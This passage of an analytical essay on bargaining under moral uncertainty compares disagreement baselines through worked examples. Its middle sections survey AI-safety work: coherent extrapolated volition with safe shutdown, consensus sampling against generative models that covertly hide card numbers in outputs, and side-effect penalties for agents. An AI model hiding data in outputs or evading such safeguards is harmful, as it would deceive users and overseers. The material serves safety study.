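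Unlike Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the ownership story specifies what would happen without a deal, and the agent could actually carry it out. But it assumes that credence entitles a theory to money, which a sceptic would question. The main support for it is the intuition that someone torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens should fund both. Lloyd raises a doubt about this intuition. Investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. Splitting a sum across whatever options are offered looks like a habit, and the moral intuition could be the same habit. Lloyd replies that the moral intuition holds up much better on reflection, though other people's intuitions may not. The story is more convincing for principals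 who have pooled their own money, but their shares would then depend on what each paid in.

Plant also uses separate shares to limit how much morality can demand. Someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that the rich must give away most of their wealth, and 90% in common-sense morality, would give away about 10% or slightly more. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George can donate his savings or buy a car, and common-sense morality is indifferent between the two. They conclude that he may do either with the common-sense share. This conflicts with Nash's condition, which they also adopt, that the solution leaves no Pareto improvement available. Donating everything is better by Singer's view and no worse by common sense, so the condition rules out the car. The Nash product can't decide between the options, because common sense gains nothing whatever George does.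 George is free to buy the car only if the condition doesn't apply to indifferent parties.

### When the split and the lottery agree

If every pound does the same amount of good and the effects of different projects add up, the two baselines give every party the same utility, as in the previous section's example of a budget divided 60:40. With diminishing returns, the baselines differ. In an example of Lloyd's, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. If a fraction h of the money goes to health, the health theory's utility is √h and the climate theory's is 1 − h. The lottery gives the health theory 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as a guaranteed 36% of the budget would. The split gives it √0.6, or 0.775. The climate theory gets 0.4 either way. The table shows the bargaining outcome from each baseline, using credences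 as exponents.

| Baseline | Disagreement point (health, climate) | Share of money for health after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Resource split | (0.775, 0.4) | 60% |
| Random dictator | (0.6, 0.4) | about 50% |
| Worst-case point | (0, 0) | about 43% |

Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money because it is risk-averse. A defender of the climate theory could reply that replacing the lottery with a certain division creates a gain, and the 60:40 split gives all of it to health. Bargaining from the lottery shares the gain, leaving health at 0.707 and climate at 0.5, both better off than under the lottery. The dispute is therefore about who should benefit when the parties avoid a gamble. Lloyd's answer follows if the shares are property, since nobody has to pay to keep what they own.

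If no party has increasing returns, the split is at least as good as the lottery for everyone, because a party with constant or diminishing returns never prefers a gamble over budgets to getting the average budget for certain. With increasing returns, the lottery can be better for everyone. Suppose two theories with equal credence favour different careers, and success in a career grows with the square of the time spent on it. Spending half the time on each career gives each theory a quarter of its maximum, while a coin toss between two full careers gives each an expected half.

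Lloyd also shows how the random-dictator baseline can turn into a proportional split of the resources. If the budget comes in indivisible units, the agent can hold a separate draw for each unit. With 100 units and a 60% chance of winning each, a theory's share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 units, the standard deviation falls to about half a point, so the result is close to a 60:40 split.

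"Acting alone" also needs a more precise definition once returns diminish. Suppose two theories with equal credence share £100. The first values only health, at √h, where h is now in pounds, and the second values health and climate equally, at √h + √c. If the second theory ignores the first, it divides its £50 evenly, so health gets £75 and climate £25. If it expects the first theory to give £50 to health, it gives its own £50 to climate. Kaczmarek and colleagues define the fallback as the outcome in which each theory's representative uses its share as the theory recommends, which is compatible with both readings. Lloyd's model uses an equilibrium, in which each theory takes account of what the others do, and so supports the second reading. The second reading makes the baseline harder to compute and leaves the first theory with £25 less for health.

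### Two charities that cancel out

Kaczmarek and colleagues' Procreation case shows what own-share spending can waste. Jane wants to give away her savings. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund a fertility charity so that more children are born, and in anti-natalism, which tells her to fund contraception so that fewer are. Both theories see some value in bed nets against malaria, though neither puts them first. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two theories' utilities are

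u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

If each theory spends its half alone, f = c = 0.5 and both utilities are 0, the same as if Jane had wasted the money, because the extra births and the prevented births cancel out. Whatever the other does, a theory loses 7 units of utility for every pound of her savings it moves from its favourite charity to bed nets, so neither can improve matters by itself. But if both fund bed nets, each gets 3.

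The Nash solution gives everything to bed nets. The two utilities add up to 6m, which is at most 6, and two numbers with a sum of 6 have the largest product when both are 3. Agreement is easy because the fallback is so poor. If the charities did not undo each other's work, so that u₁ = 10f + 3m and u₂ = 10c + 3m, each theory would get 5 by spending its own share alone. Neither would then agree to give everything to bed nets, which would still give each theory only 3.

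The lottery also gives each theory an expected value of 0 here, from an even chance of 10 or −10, so it leads to the same agreement. The two baselines would differ only if the parties failed to agree. The lottery would then give all the money to one of the two charities, which would have some effect, whereas splitting the money would achieve nothing that either theory values.

A theory with more credence can get more from the bargain. If Jane has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the payoffs when each theory spends its own share are (2, −2). The Nash solution with equal exponents, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use, then puts about 12% of her money into fertility and 88% into bed nets. With her credences as exponents, fertility gets about 17%. Once her credence in total utilitarianism passes 65%, that theory does better when each spends its own share than when all the money goes to bed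 nets.

Plant similarly argues that a theory with £1,000 facing an opposed theory with £1 may prefer to put up with the slight counteraction, so the two would split the pot. This is right if a deal requires both to give up their favourite charity altogether, but they could make a smaller deal. The rich theory can match the poor one's pound, so that £2 goes to the compromise and £999 to the rich theory's favourite. Both theories gain, because the two pounds would otherwise have cancelled out. In Jane's case, at 90% credence in total utilitarianism, an 80:20 division between fertility and bed nets gives (8.6, −7.4), compared with (8, −8) if each theory spends alone.

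### How good a compromise has to be

The version of Jane's case without cancellation illustrates the rule of thumb that two parties with equal shares will put everything into a compromise project only if each thinks it at least half as good as its own favourite. This is because a party that refuses has only half the budget to spend on its favourite, while agreeing puts the whole budget into the compromise. A party with 90% of the money needs a compromise that is 90% as good as its favourite, and a party with 10% needs one only 10% as good. If value grows with the square root of spending, the threshold for equal shares rises from 50% to about 71%. If the parties' favourites cancel out completely, as in Procreation, a compromise with any positive value is enough.

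The rule covers deals that put the whole budget into a compromise, and it is too strict for partial deals. Suppose the first party thinks a compromise is 90% as good as its favourite and the second thinks it is only 20% as good. The second would refuse to put the whole budget into it. But if 60% of the money goes to the compromise and 40% to the second party's favourite, the first party gets 0.54 and the second gets 0.52, both more than the 0.5 each would get alone. If returns are constant and neither party values the other's favourite, such a deal exists exactly when the two percentages add up to more than 100.

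The Moral Parliament Tool, built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets users assign credences to worldviews, which combine moral commitments with attitudes to risk, and then choose a method for dividing a budget among charitable projects. One method, Moral Marketplace, gives each worldview its own share to spend. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues define the tool's Nash Bargaining option as Moral Marketplace plus the ability to move to allocations that improve on each worldview's own-share result, so the default for bargaining is the resource split.

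According to Rethink Priorities, the two methods behave very similarly, and both spread money more widely than the tool's other methods. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, six worldviews each get a sixth of the money to spend on five projects against COVID-19. They fund every project except the enforcement of mask rules, which none of them values much.

The team informally explains the similarity from its experience with the tool. Each worldview usually had a project that suited it well, so almost any change to the default made some worldview worse off. Bargains did sometimes occur, as when the team applied the tool to spending on farmed animals and the worldviews agreed to shift all the money for fish to chickens, shrimp and insects. But bargains were rare enough that the default nearly determined the outcome by itself.

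When the team used a neutral zero as the default instead, compromises appeared, but many worldviews would have preferred their own slice of the budget. As the previous section showed, a party that bargains from its worst point, with its credence as its exponent, gets at least that proportion of its best available utility. If returns are constant and the party places no value on the others' projects, its own slice would give it no more than this. With diminishing returns, its own slice can give it more. In Lloyd's example, bargaining from (0, 0) leaves the health theory with 43% of the money, and it would do better with its own 60%. Rethink Priorities assumed diminishing returns in its published examples, which may partly explain why many worldviews preferred their own slice. A party can also do worse by bargaining than by keeping its slice if it benefits from what the others would fund on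 their own.

The scarcity of bargains is therefore not in itself an argument against own-share spending. If every worldview has a project that suits it, and none funds anything harmful by another's standards, dividing the budget may already leave no Pareto improvements to bargain for. An agent who wants the theories to converge on shared projects would have to give them a worse fallback and explain why theories that could each fund something they value should bargain as if they couldn't.

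### Acts that cannot be divided

Some resources are hard to divide in practice. Plant notes that someone who spends 60% of a career in international development and 40% in AI safety research is unlikely to do well in either. It may be better to specialise in one and donate more to the other. Lloyd models such an arrangement as a sale, using the example of Kathleen, who has some credence in a theory that favours climate research and some in one that favours donations to health charities. Each theory owns a share of her savings and working hours, and the health theory can sell some of its hours to the climate theory. If climate research is only available as a full-time career, the climate theory must buy all of the health theory's hours, which it may not be able to afford. If it can't, both theories put their hours into better-paid software work and donate their own shares of the income.

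In other cases, a literal split is absurd. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe two flooding mineshafts, one holding 10 giraffes and the other 20 canaries. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, and dividing the bricks between the shafts kills every animal. On one theory, a canary's life is worth as much as a giraffe's, and on the other it is worth a quarter as much. With equal credence in each theory, giving each half the bricks would produce the worst outcome on both. Similarly, Plant rejects the idea that a diner who is 40% sure that eating meat is seriously wrong should order 40% less of it, because eating the remaining 60% would still be seriously wrong on the stricter view.

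For discrete choices like these, Kaczmarek and colleagues go back to the random-dictator lottery. They use own-share spending as the fallback only for divisible resources. In the mineshaft case, the lottery is worth 15 to the theory that counts the animals equally and 7.5 to the other. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8 respectively, so both theories agree to that instead of holding the lottery.

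In their Trolley case, the parties have nothing to agree on. A trolley is about to kill two strangers, and the agent can stop it only by pushing a man, George, onto the track, killing him. The agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it. The push can't be divided in proportion to these credences. Even if the agent could dangle George's legs over the track, so that he survives and one stranger is saved, this would still violate his rights under the second theory. Without a deal, the agent pushes George with 10% probability.

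One of the three authors finds that plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They offer an alternative rule, similar to Bostrom's device, under which the theories expect a draw but the agent takes the option most likely to be drawn. In Trolley, the agent leaves George alone. The parties' fallback is the same under both rules, and only the agent's final act differs. The alternative rule avoids a 10% chance of killing George, but it leaves the less probable theory with no influence over this choice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each theory owns a share of the agent's decisions.

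## Doing nothing

In the Trolley case, the agent could also do nothing unless the theories agree on something better. George is then safe, and the agent needs neither a draw nor a way to divide a push. If a₀ stands for doing nothing, the inaction baseline gives party i the disagreement utility

dᵢ = uᵢ(a₀)

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give doing nothing as an example of an exogenous disagreement point, meaning one that the utilities of the available options do not determine. Their other example is the option that would be best if morality were ignored. For Kira that is the pork pie, which she is 60% sure is wrong, so it seems an odd starting point for bargaining among her moral theories.

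### The case for waiting for agreement

The lottery and the resource split both let a party act on its ideal without anyone else's consent. With inaction as the baseline, the agent acts only if every party expects to do at least as well as it would if the agent did nothing. An act that some theory considers terrible can't be part of a deal unless that theory gets enough in return to make up for it. Similarly, someone who owns nine tenths of a house often may not knock it down without the other owner's agreement.

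If the fallback is doing nothing, the parties also don't have to declare a favourite. Kira's rule against pork is indifferent between the linguine and the curry, but this doesn't affect the baseline, and neither does listing a second curry. Extreme options don't affect it either. In the earlier example, adding an improbable theory's appalling favourite to the menu lowered the probable theory's fallback from 0.99 to 0, but it would not change a fallback of doing nothing.

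### Proposals that stop without agreement

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies this kind of caution to all of humanity. He proposes that an extremely powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm preference among 10% of people might offset a weak and muddled one among 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering the world towards a particular outcome. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI leaves the problem pending instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

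If humanity's wishes do not cohere at all, Yudkowsky would accept a rule under which the AI tries a second way of extrapolating them and, if that doesn't work either, fails. In his view, forcing an answer would mean answering some question other than what humanity wants. Later in the same document, he withdrew part of this scheme. He decided that the rules about how much agreement an action needs should not be fixed in the AI's first version, because people who must compromise on everything will find it almost impossible to agree to drop that requirement.

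A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies the fallback issue by issue. If people agree that they don't want an AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. The page also describes a staged procedure in which extrapolated versions of the project's contributors can reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they also reject a filtered second version, the AI shuts down safely. But for some disagreements, the page recommends a random choice over inaction. If two people want juice, you can carry only one kind, and they don't like any of the same kinds, it recommends tossing a coin or something similar rather than bringing nothing.

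In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky rejects the random-dictator baseline, crediting Thomas Cederborg with the argument. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and the others consider this 100 times as bad as their own ideal is good. A lottery over favourites is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority, slightly worse than nothing, so they would let the 1% have all the resources in return for not doing harm. The Nash solution with credences or population shares as exponents would make the majority concede much less, as the example of the extreme favourite showed. Still, with inaction as the baseline, the 1% could gain nothing from the prospect of hell.

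Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a precise procedure for combining AI models, some of which may be unsafe in ways that nobody could detect by inspecting their outputs. An image might conceal a credit card number, for example. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then repeats these steps for up to R rounds:

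1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns an output, the algorithm abstains. With three models, two of them assumed safe, it always accepts an output if all three give it the same probability. If two models give the output a probability of 0.001 and the third gives it 0.5, the ratio is 0.001/0.167, so the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about 0.006.

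Whichever outputs turn out to be unsafe, the chance of returning one of them is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. In a single round, the chance of drawing y is the average of the k models' probabilities for y, and multiplying it by the ratio in step 3 gives the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. The sum of these averages over the unsafe outputs can't exceed the average chance of an unsafe output among any s models, including the safest ones. Running R rounds multiplies the risk by at most R.

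The drawback is that the algorithm may abstain, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round succeeds and R is the number of rounds. Kalai and colleagues bound this probability when most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is about 35% after 10 rounds and just under 1% after 44.

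Kalai and colleagues compare their method, consensus sampling, with a random-dictator lottery, which picks a model at random and uses whatever it produces. One of their three image sources hid a card number in every picture, so the lottery would return a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. They acknowledge that this was an easy test, because the unsafe source gave its own images a probability of 1, which made it easy to catch.

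Their guarantee counts abstaining as safe by definition. Even harmless language models may overlap very little on long answers, in which case the algorithm would hardly ever answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes the method less useful, and proposes a variant that always returns something. Abstaining matters little when someone wants a picture of a horse, but it matters much more when someone asks how to treat a snake bite.

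### Whose inaction, from when and for how long

Doing nothing is much harder to define for an agent already involved in events than for an image generator, which can return nothing. Researchers designing penalties for an AI's side effects have run into this problem because they need to compare what the AI did with what would have happened otherwise.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, distinguish an agent that was never deployed from one that is present but takes no action. The two can have different effects, since parents watch their children more closely at a beach with no lifeguard than at one with an idle lifeguard on duty. When several principals share an agent, we also need to know whether the principals stop acting too. Two siblings whose joint fund pays out nothing can still spend their own money, so "nothing"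 for the fund may closely resemble the resource-split baseline.

An inaction baseline also depends on when the inaction starts. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end, where it would break. The vase is broken in the baseline if inaction means never having acted, but intact if it means doing nothing from now on. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that comparing an agent's results with a world where it never acted gives it a reason to reverse what it has done, even if the reversal is harmful.

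For bargaining, inaction from now on seems the better baseline, because a fallback should still be possible. A surgeon halfway through an operation can stop, but can no longer leave the patient untouched. However, earlier actions can then shape the baseline, which a party may be able to exploit.

Inaction could last for one decision, a year or forever, and the length affects the result if delay is worse for some parties than for others. Suppose two theories with equal credence are dividing a budget, and each theory's utility equals its share. If doing nothing lasts forever and is worth 0 to both, they split the budget evenly. If it lasts only a year, they then face the same decision with less to gain. The split is still even if the delay reduces the budget's value by the same proportion for both theories. But if it reduces the value by 10% for the first theory and 2% for the second, the second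 gets five sixths of the budget. Making that deal a year later would give them (0.15, 0.817). If this is the disagreement point and they divide the remaining 0.033 equally, they get (0.167, 0.833), which is the same deal. A theory concerned with famine would therefore get much less than one concerned with old buildings, only because famine is more urgent.

Uncertainty about the results of inaction is less of a problem. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, has to compare distributions of outcomes because inaction can lead to different results when events are random or chaotic. Bargaining models already assign utilities to lotteries, so dᵢ can be party i's expected utility if the agent does nothing.

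Doing nothing also differs from keeping things as they are. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the agent does nothing, the customer eats the sushi. To keep things as they are, the agent would have to take the dish off the belt. In the vase example, too, doing nothing lets events run, while preserving the present state requires interfering with them. This distinction is easy to miss in proposals that sound passive. The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, where people's wishes could develop in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable paths open and not choose among them. Keeping a path open might take a great deal of action if events are about to close it.

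### Why inaction is not neutral

The main objection to this baseline is that doing nothing also has consequences, which some parties will like much better than others do. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing is likely to cause a crash. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't help if the AI took over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

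Inaction as a baseline tends to favor moral theories that mostly forbid things. If Kira orders nothing, she goes hungry. That is the worst result on the view that only human welfare counts, but it complies perfectly with the rule against pork. The Nash formula then can't choose between dishes, because the rule has nothing to gain from any of them and the product is zero whatever she orders. Kira would have to take the rule out of the product and use it to limit which dishes she may order. In Trolley, doing nothing is the ideal outcome for the theory that forbids the push. The agent would leave George alone even with 90% credence in the theory that requires pushing him, because the other theory could veto any change.

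Yudkowsky's discussion of calling off his project also illustrates the difficulty. He writes that the programmers can always say no before the AI's final activation, leaving humanity no worse off than before. A few lines later, he suggests that pressing on with a flawed plan might be better than giving up and letting "humanity perish". The two remarks are consistent only because he thought humanity's situation without the project was already desperate. A reader commenting on the Arbital page makes a related point about someone who becomes dictator of the world and wants to be fair. People would have a justified complaint whether the dictator redistributed all resources equally or did nothing.

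### When a 1% theory decides everything

Condition (3) in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt states exactly when a bad baseline outweighs credence, as in the earlier example of a theory with 1% credence. Suppose theory 1 prefers a₁, theory 2 prefers a₂, and the agent can choose either option or a lottery between them. Both theories consider a₂ better than doing nothing. Let t be the probability of a₂. As t rises from 0 to 1, theory 1's utility falls by D₁ = u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂), and theory 2's rises by D₂ = u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁). The logarithm of the Nash product is

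p₁ log(u₁(a₁) − tD₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a₁) + tD₂ − d₂)

The slope of this function falls steadily as t increases. So a₂ wins outright if the function is still rising at t = 1, which means that

p₂D₂/(u₂(a₂) − d₂) > p₁D₁/(u₁(a₂) − d₁)

Rearranging gives condition (3):

p₂/p₁ > [D₁/(u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂)/D₂]

The first bracket compares how much worse a₂ is than a₁ with how much better a₂ is than inaction, both according to theory 1. It is tiny if inaction is a disaster under theory 1. The second bracket is close to 1 if inaction is about as bad as a₁ under theory 2.

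Suppose a health ministry must choose between two vaccines during an epidemic. It has 99% credence in a theory that ranks the first vaccine higher because it is cheaper, and 1% in a theory that counts only animals and ranks the second higher because its makers tested it on fewer of them. The vaccines are worth a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1). Doing nothing lets the epidemic continue, which is worth −1000 to the first theory but only −0.1 to the second. The right side of the condition is then (1/1000) × (1.1/1) = 0.0011. The ratio of credences is 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, which is larger, so the condition holds and the ministry buys the second vaccine.

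The reason is that switching from the first vaccine to the second lowers theory 1's gain over inaction from 1001 to 1000, a loss of 0.1%, while theory 2's gain rises elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.1. Even with an exponent of 0.01, that increase raises the product by 2.4%, which more than makes up for theory 1's loss. With the random-dictator baseline, however, the ministry would choose the first vaccine with probability 0.99, since the two theories have nothing to trade.

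The result depends heavily on how bad inaction is for the probable theory. The table keeps its value to theory 2 at −0.1.

| Value of inaction to theory 1 | Probability of choosing a₂ |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.01 |
| −50 | 0.41 |
| −100 | 0.91 |
| −109 or less | 1 |

If inaction were worth −1000 to both theories, a₁ would win outright. So an improbable theory controls the outcome only if inaction is much less bad according to it than according to the probable theory.

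This is almost the reverse of the fanaticism that troubles people about maximising expected choiceworthiness. There, an improbable theory can dominate because the stakes are enormous if it is true, whereas with the inaction baseline it can dominate because what the probable theory counts as a disaster is hardly bad on the improbable one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the usual worry with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. The inaction baseline handles this case well. Doing nothing is as good as helping insects on her more probable view, and as good as ordinary charity on the other. If her two options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), inaction is therefore worth (0, 0), and the Nash solution gives helping insects only a tiny chance, equal to her credence in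 their sentience.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were unsure whether real cases meet condition (3), but such cases are easy to think of. The vaccine example requires only an emergency and an improbable theory on which the victims don't matter.

### Possible repairs

The modeller could cap the losses by counting inaction as no worse for any party than the worst of the options under consideration. In the vaccine case, this moves the disagreement point to (0, 0) and returns the first vaccine's probability to 0.99. But the disagreement point is then the worst-case point, and doing nothing no longer affects the result. A looser cap, at some multiple of each party's stake in the choice, would keep inaction relevant, but the table shows that the result would depend heavily on the multiple. A cap of 10 times the stake gives the second vaccine a 1% chance and a cap of 50 times gives it 41%, with no obvious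 reason to prefer either cap. A cap also does not help if the improbable theory values inaction highly. If doing nothing is worth 0.9 to that theory, its favourite option is chosen with a probability of about 0.90, even after the cap raises the other theory's fallback to 0.

A second repair replaces literal inaction with a minimal policy known to be safe. A driver whose passengers can't agree on a destination can pull over and stop instead of letting go of the wheel. If such a policy were worth −1 to the probable theory in the vaccine case and −0.1 to the other, the first vaccine would win outright. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they call it an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. In bargaining, the parties also have to agree on what is safe. Passengers can usually agree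 to stop. The ministry's minimal policy might be to vaccinate only the most vulnerable people, but it would still have to choose a vaccine.

We could also accept the result as a fair measure of bargaining strength. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the outcome is unsurprising, since the probable theory has a very weak bargaining position, but they add that this won't reassure anyone who already found the outcome objectionable. The reply suits principals better than moral theories. If nothing happens unless everyone agrees, the person who can most easily bear a failure does have an advantage, and the model rightly predicts that others will concede more and that people will pretend not to mind failure. This doesn't show that the advantage is fair, just as a starving person's willingness to accept low wages doesn't show that the wages are just. It is hard to see where such an advantage would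 come from between moral theories in one agent. A ministry that is 99% sure that inaction would be a catastrophe will not let the epidemic continue just because its theories disagree about which vaccine to buy, so the improbable theory would owe its strength to a threat that the ministry would never carry out.

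## Keeping the current state

A ministry whose theories disagree about a new vaccine would probably keep its existing measures, such as masks and travel limits, while the argument went on. The status-quo baseline assumes this. If s stands for the continuation of the current state, policy or course of events, party i's disagreement utility is

dᵢ = uᵢ(s)

When principals fail to agree, the current state often continues. If a parliament rejects a bill, the existing law stands, and if two partners in a firm can't agree on new terms, they usually carry on under the old ones. The parties can also observe this baseline. The partners can read their current contract, and they have worked under it long enough to know what it is worth to them. By contrast, a modeller has to know every party's favourite option to compute the random-dictator lottery, and has to predict a world in which the agent stops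 acting to use the inaction baseline.

Another reason is that people make plans around existing arrangements. A pensioner may have bought a house relying on a promised income. If the status quo is the baseline, no agreement can cut that income without compensating the pensioner. But this reason applies equally to the expectations of people who profit from an unfair arrangement. A legislature can also compensate people for disrupted plans without giving each of them a veto.

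### Why a party would take part

A more practical argument is that parties will not join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than staying out. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations deciding whether to build one very powerful AI system together, and a couple deciding whether to share a household robot, when each party could get its own instead. If the shared system would serve one nation worse than its own would, that nation will build its own, and it no longer matters whose values the shared system should have followed. Critch worries that the nations would then race each other and have less time to make either system safe.

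This argument limits the possible agreements but doesn't determine which one to choose. Critch uses the fact that a policy is Pareto optimal, or on the Pareto frontier, only if it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. In the quarter-circle example from the first section, with the status quo at (0.2, 0.8), party 2 will reject any policy that puts a weight of more than 0.43 on party 1's utility, and party 1 will reject any that puts less than 0.17 on it. Both prefer any weight in between to the status quo. With that section's exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, the Nash solution is (0.562, 0.827), which is the best policy when party 1's utility has a weight of about 0.40. But both parties would also accept a weight of 0.20.

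The participation argument supports guaranteeing each party a minimum, but not measuring each party's gains from that minimum, as the Nash formula does. In the model from Binmore and colleagues, for example, the 30-cent outside option left an even division of the dollar unchanged.

The argument also concerns a party's best alternative to joining, which may not be the present state. Suppose each of Critch's nations values today's situation at 0.6, a shared system at 0.5 and an arms race at 0.3. If refusing to share leads to an arms race, both nations should share. A modeller who used today's situation as the baseline would wrongly conclude that neither would agree to share.

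*A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) distinguishes the status quo from the threat point and lets the final allocation depend on both. For a union, the status quo might be the current contract and the threat point a strike. This is more realistic, but it leads to a class of solutions, with no simple formula like Nash's.

A floor also doesn't guarantee that anyone will get more than the minimum. In a game from *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three language models represented three constituencies, which would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if a vote failed. The second representative asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60, which was the Nash solution among the available plans with equal weights. But the first representative controlled the ballot and offered a plan that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The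 second representative couldn't put the better plan to a vote, so it could only protect its constituency from a loss by vetoing the offer, and everyone got the fallback.

### Four meanings of the current state

"The current state continues" can mean that things stay exactly as they are, that present trends continue, or that the existing rule or policy stays in force regardless of its effects. A participant in the 2014 thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested a fourth reading for moral theories, the conduct of a typical decent person who is kind to family, gives something to good causes, tells white lies, cheats a little on taxes and doesn't murder anyone.

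These readings can lead to very different decisions. Suppose Ines owns 80 hectares of old forest and divides her credence between two theories. One ranks outcomes only by how much of the forest will be standing in ten years, and the other only by how much timber people will have got from it by then. Both give every hectare equal value. Ines fells 2 hectares a year and plans to stop after five more years. A typical decent owner in her district fells 3 hectares a year.

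| Reading of the status quo | Hectares felled in ten years | Hectares left |
|---|---|---|
| Present state frozen | 0 | 80 |
| Present trend continued | 20 | 60 |
| Existing plan followed | 10 | 70 |
| Conduct of a typical decent owner | 30 | 50 |

Each hectare felled is a gain for one theory and a loss for the other, so no change from any of these baselines could be a gain for both. The Nash solution is therefore the baseline, whatever Ines's credences are. On the fourth reading, she would fell 30 hectares even if she were 99% sure that only the forest matters.

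For principals, the best reading of the status quo is usually the existing rule, because a law or contract often determines what happens if nobody agrees to change it. Freezing the present state may take more effort than any other course, and to do that, Ines would have to abandon her plan. Continuing the trend requires a forecast, so this reading is less directly observable, and principals may disagree about the forecast.

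The typical-person reading has the merit of ignoring the agent's own history, so a cruel person's moral theories would not have to start bargaining from that person's cruel conduct. In the thread, the reading's proponent wanted to combine it with more bargaining power for the more probable theories, since typical conduct doesn't depend on what the agent believes. But typical conduct varies between societies, and deciding which typical people are decent takes the kind of moral judgement that the theories were supposed to provide.

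This baseline can also give one theory everything. If typical decent diners at Kira's restaurant order the pork pie, the baseline is already the best dish according to the theory that only human welfare counts. That theory will veto any other dish, so Kira will eat the pie even though she is 60% sure that eating it is wrong.

### Inertia and unanimous consent

A single person can also stick to the present out of caution. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), describes an agent who has no single probability for an uncertain event and works with a set of estimates instead. The agent prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility on every estimate, so many pairs of options have no ranking. Bewley then adds an inertia assumption, which is that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. In symbols, the agent moves from s to a only if

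E_q[u(a)] > E_q[u(s)] for every estimate q in the set

where E_q is the expected value calculated with estimate q.

Suppose a farmer grows wheat, which earns 100 in any weather. A new crop would earn 160 in a wet year and 60 in a dry one, so if q is the probability of a wet year, it would earn 60 + 100q on average. The farmer's estimates of q range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the new crop's average earnings range from 90 to 130. Since it does worse than wheat on the lowest estimates, the farmer stays with wheat. Another farmer with the same estimates who already grew the new crop would keep growing it, because wheat does worse on the highest estimates.

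If we assign each estimate to a different subagent and let any subagent block a change, Bewley's rule requires unanimous consent to leave the status quo, which is also the first effect of the status-quo baseline in a bargaining model. This parallel shows how a person made up of reasonable parts could seem stubborn, but it is only a weak argument for the baseline. Bewley's inertia assumption is that an agent with no preference between the options keeps the status quo. Without it, the farmer, who has no preference between the two crops, may choose either. Anyone who doubts that subagents should bargain from the status quo can doubt this assumption too.

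Subagents who can make separate deals can also agree to some changes that Bewley's agent would reject. Suppose two subagents share the farm's earnings equally, so that wheat gives each of them 50. One puts the chance of a wet year at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. They could plant the new crop and agree that the optimist gets 110 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while the pessimist gets 50 in a wet year and 60 in a dry one. The optimist expects 0.7 × 110 = 77 and the pessimist expects 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 60 = 57, so both prefer this to wheat.

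Critch proves more generally that when parties have different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy gives more priority over time to the party whose beliefs better predict what the shared agent observes. But if the year turns out dry, the optimist gets nothing and would have been better off with wheat. Someone can therefore want to quit a deal that everyone had reason to join, so the deal will last only if it is binding.

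### How people judge and bargain

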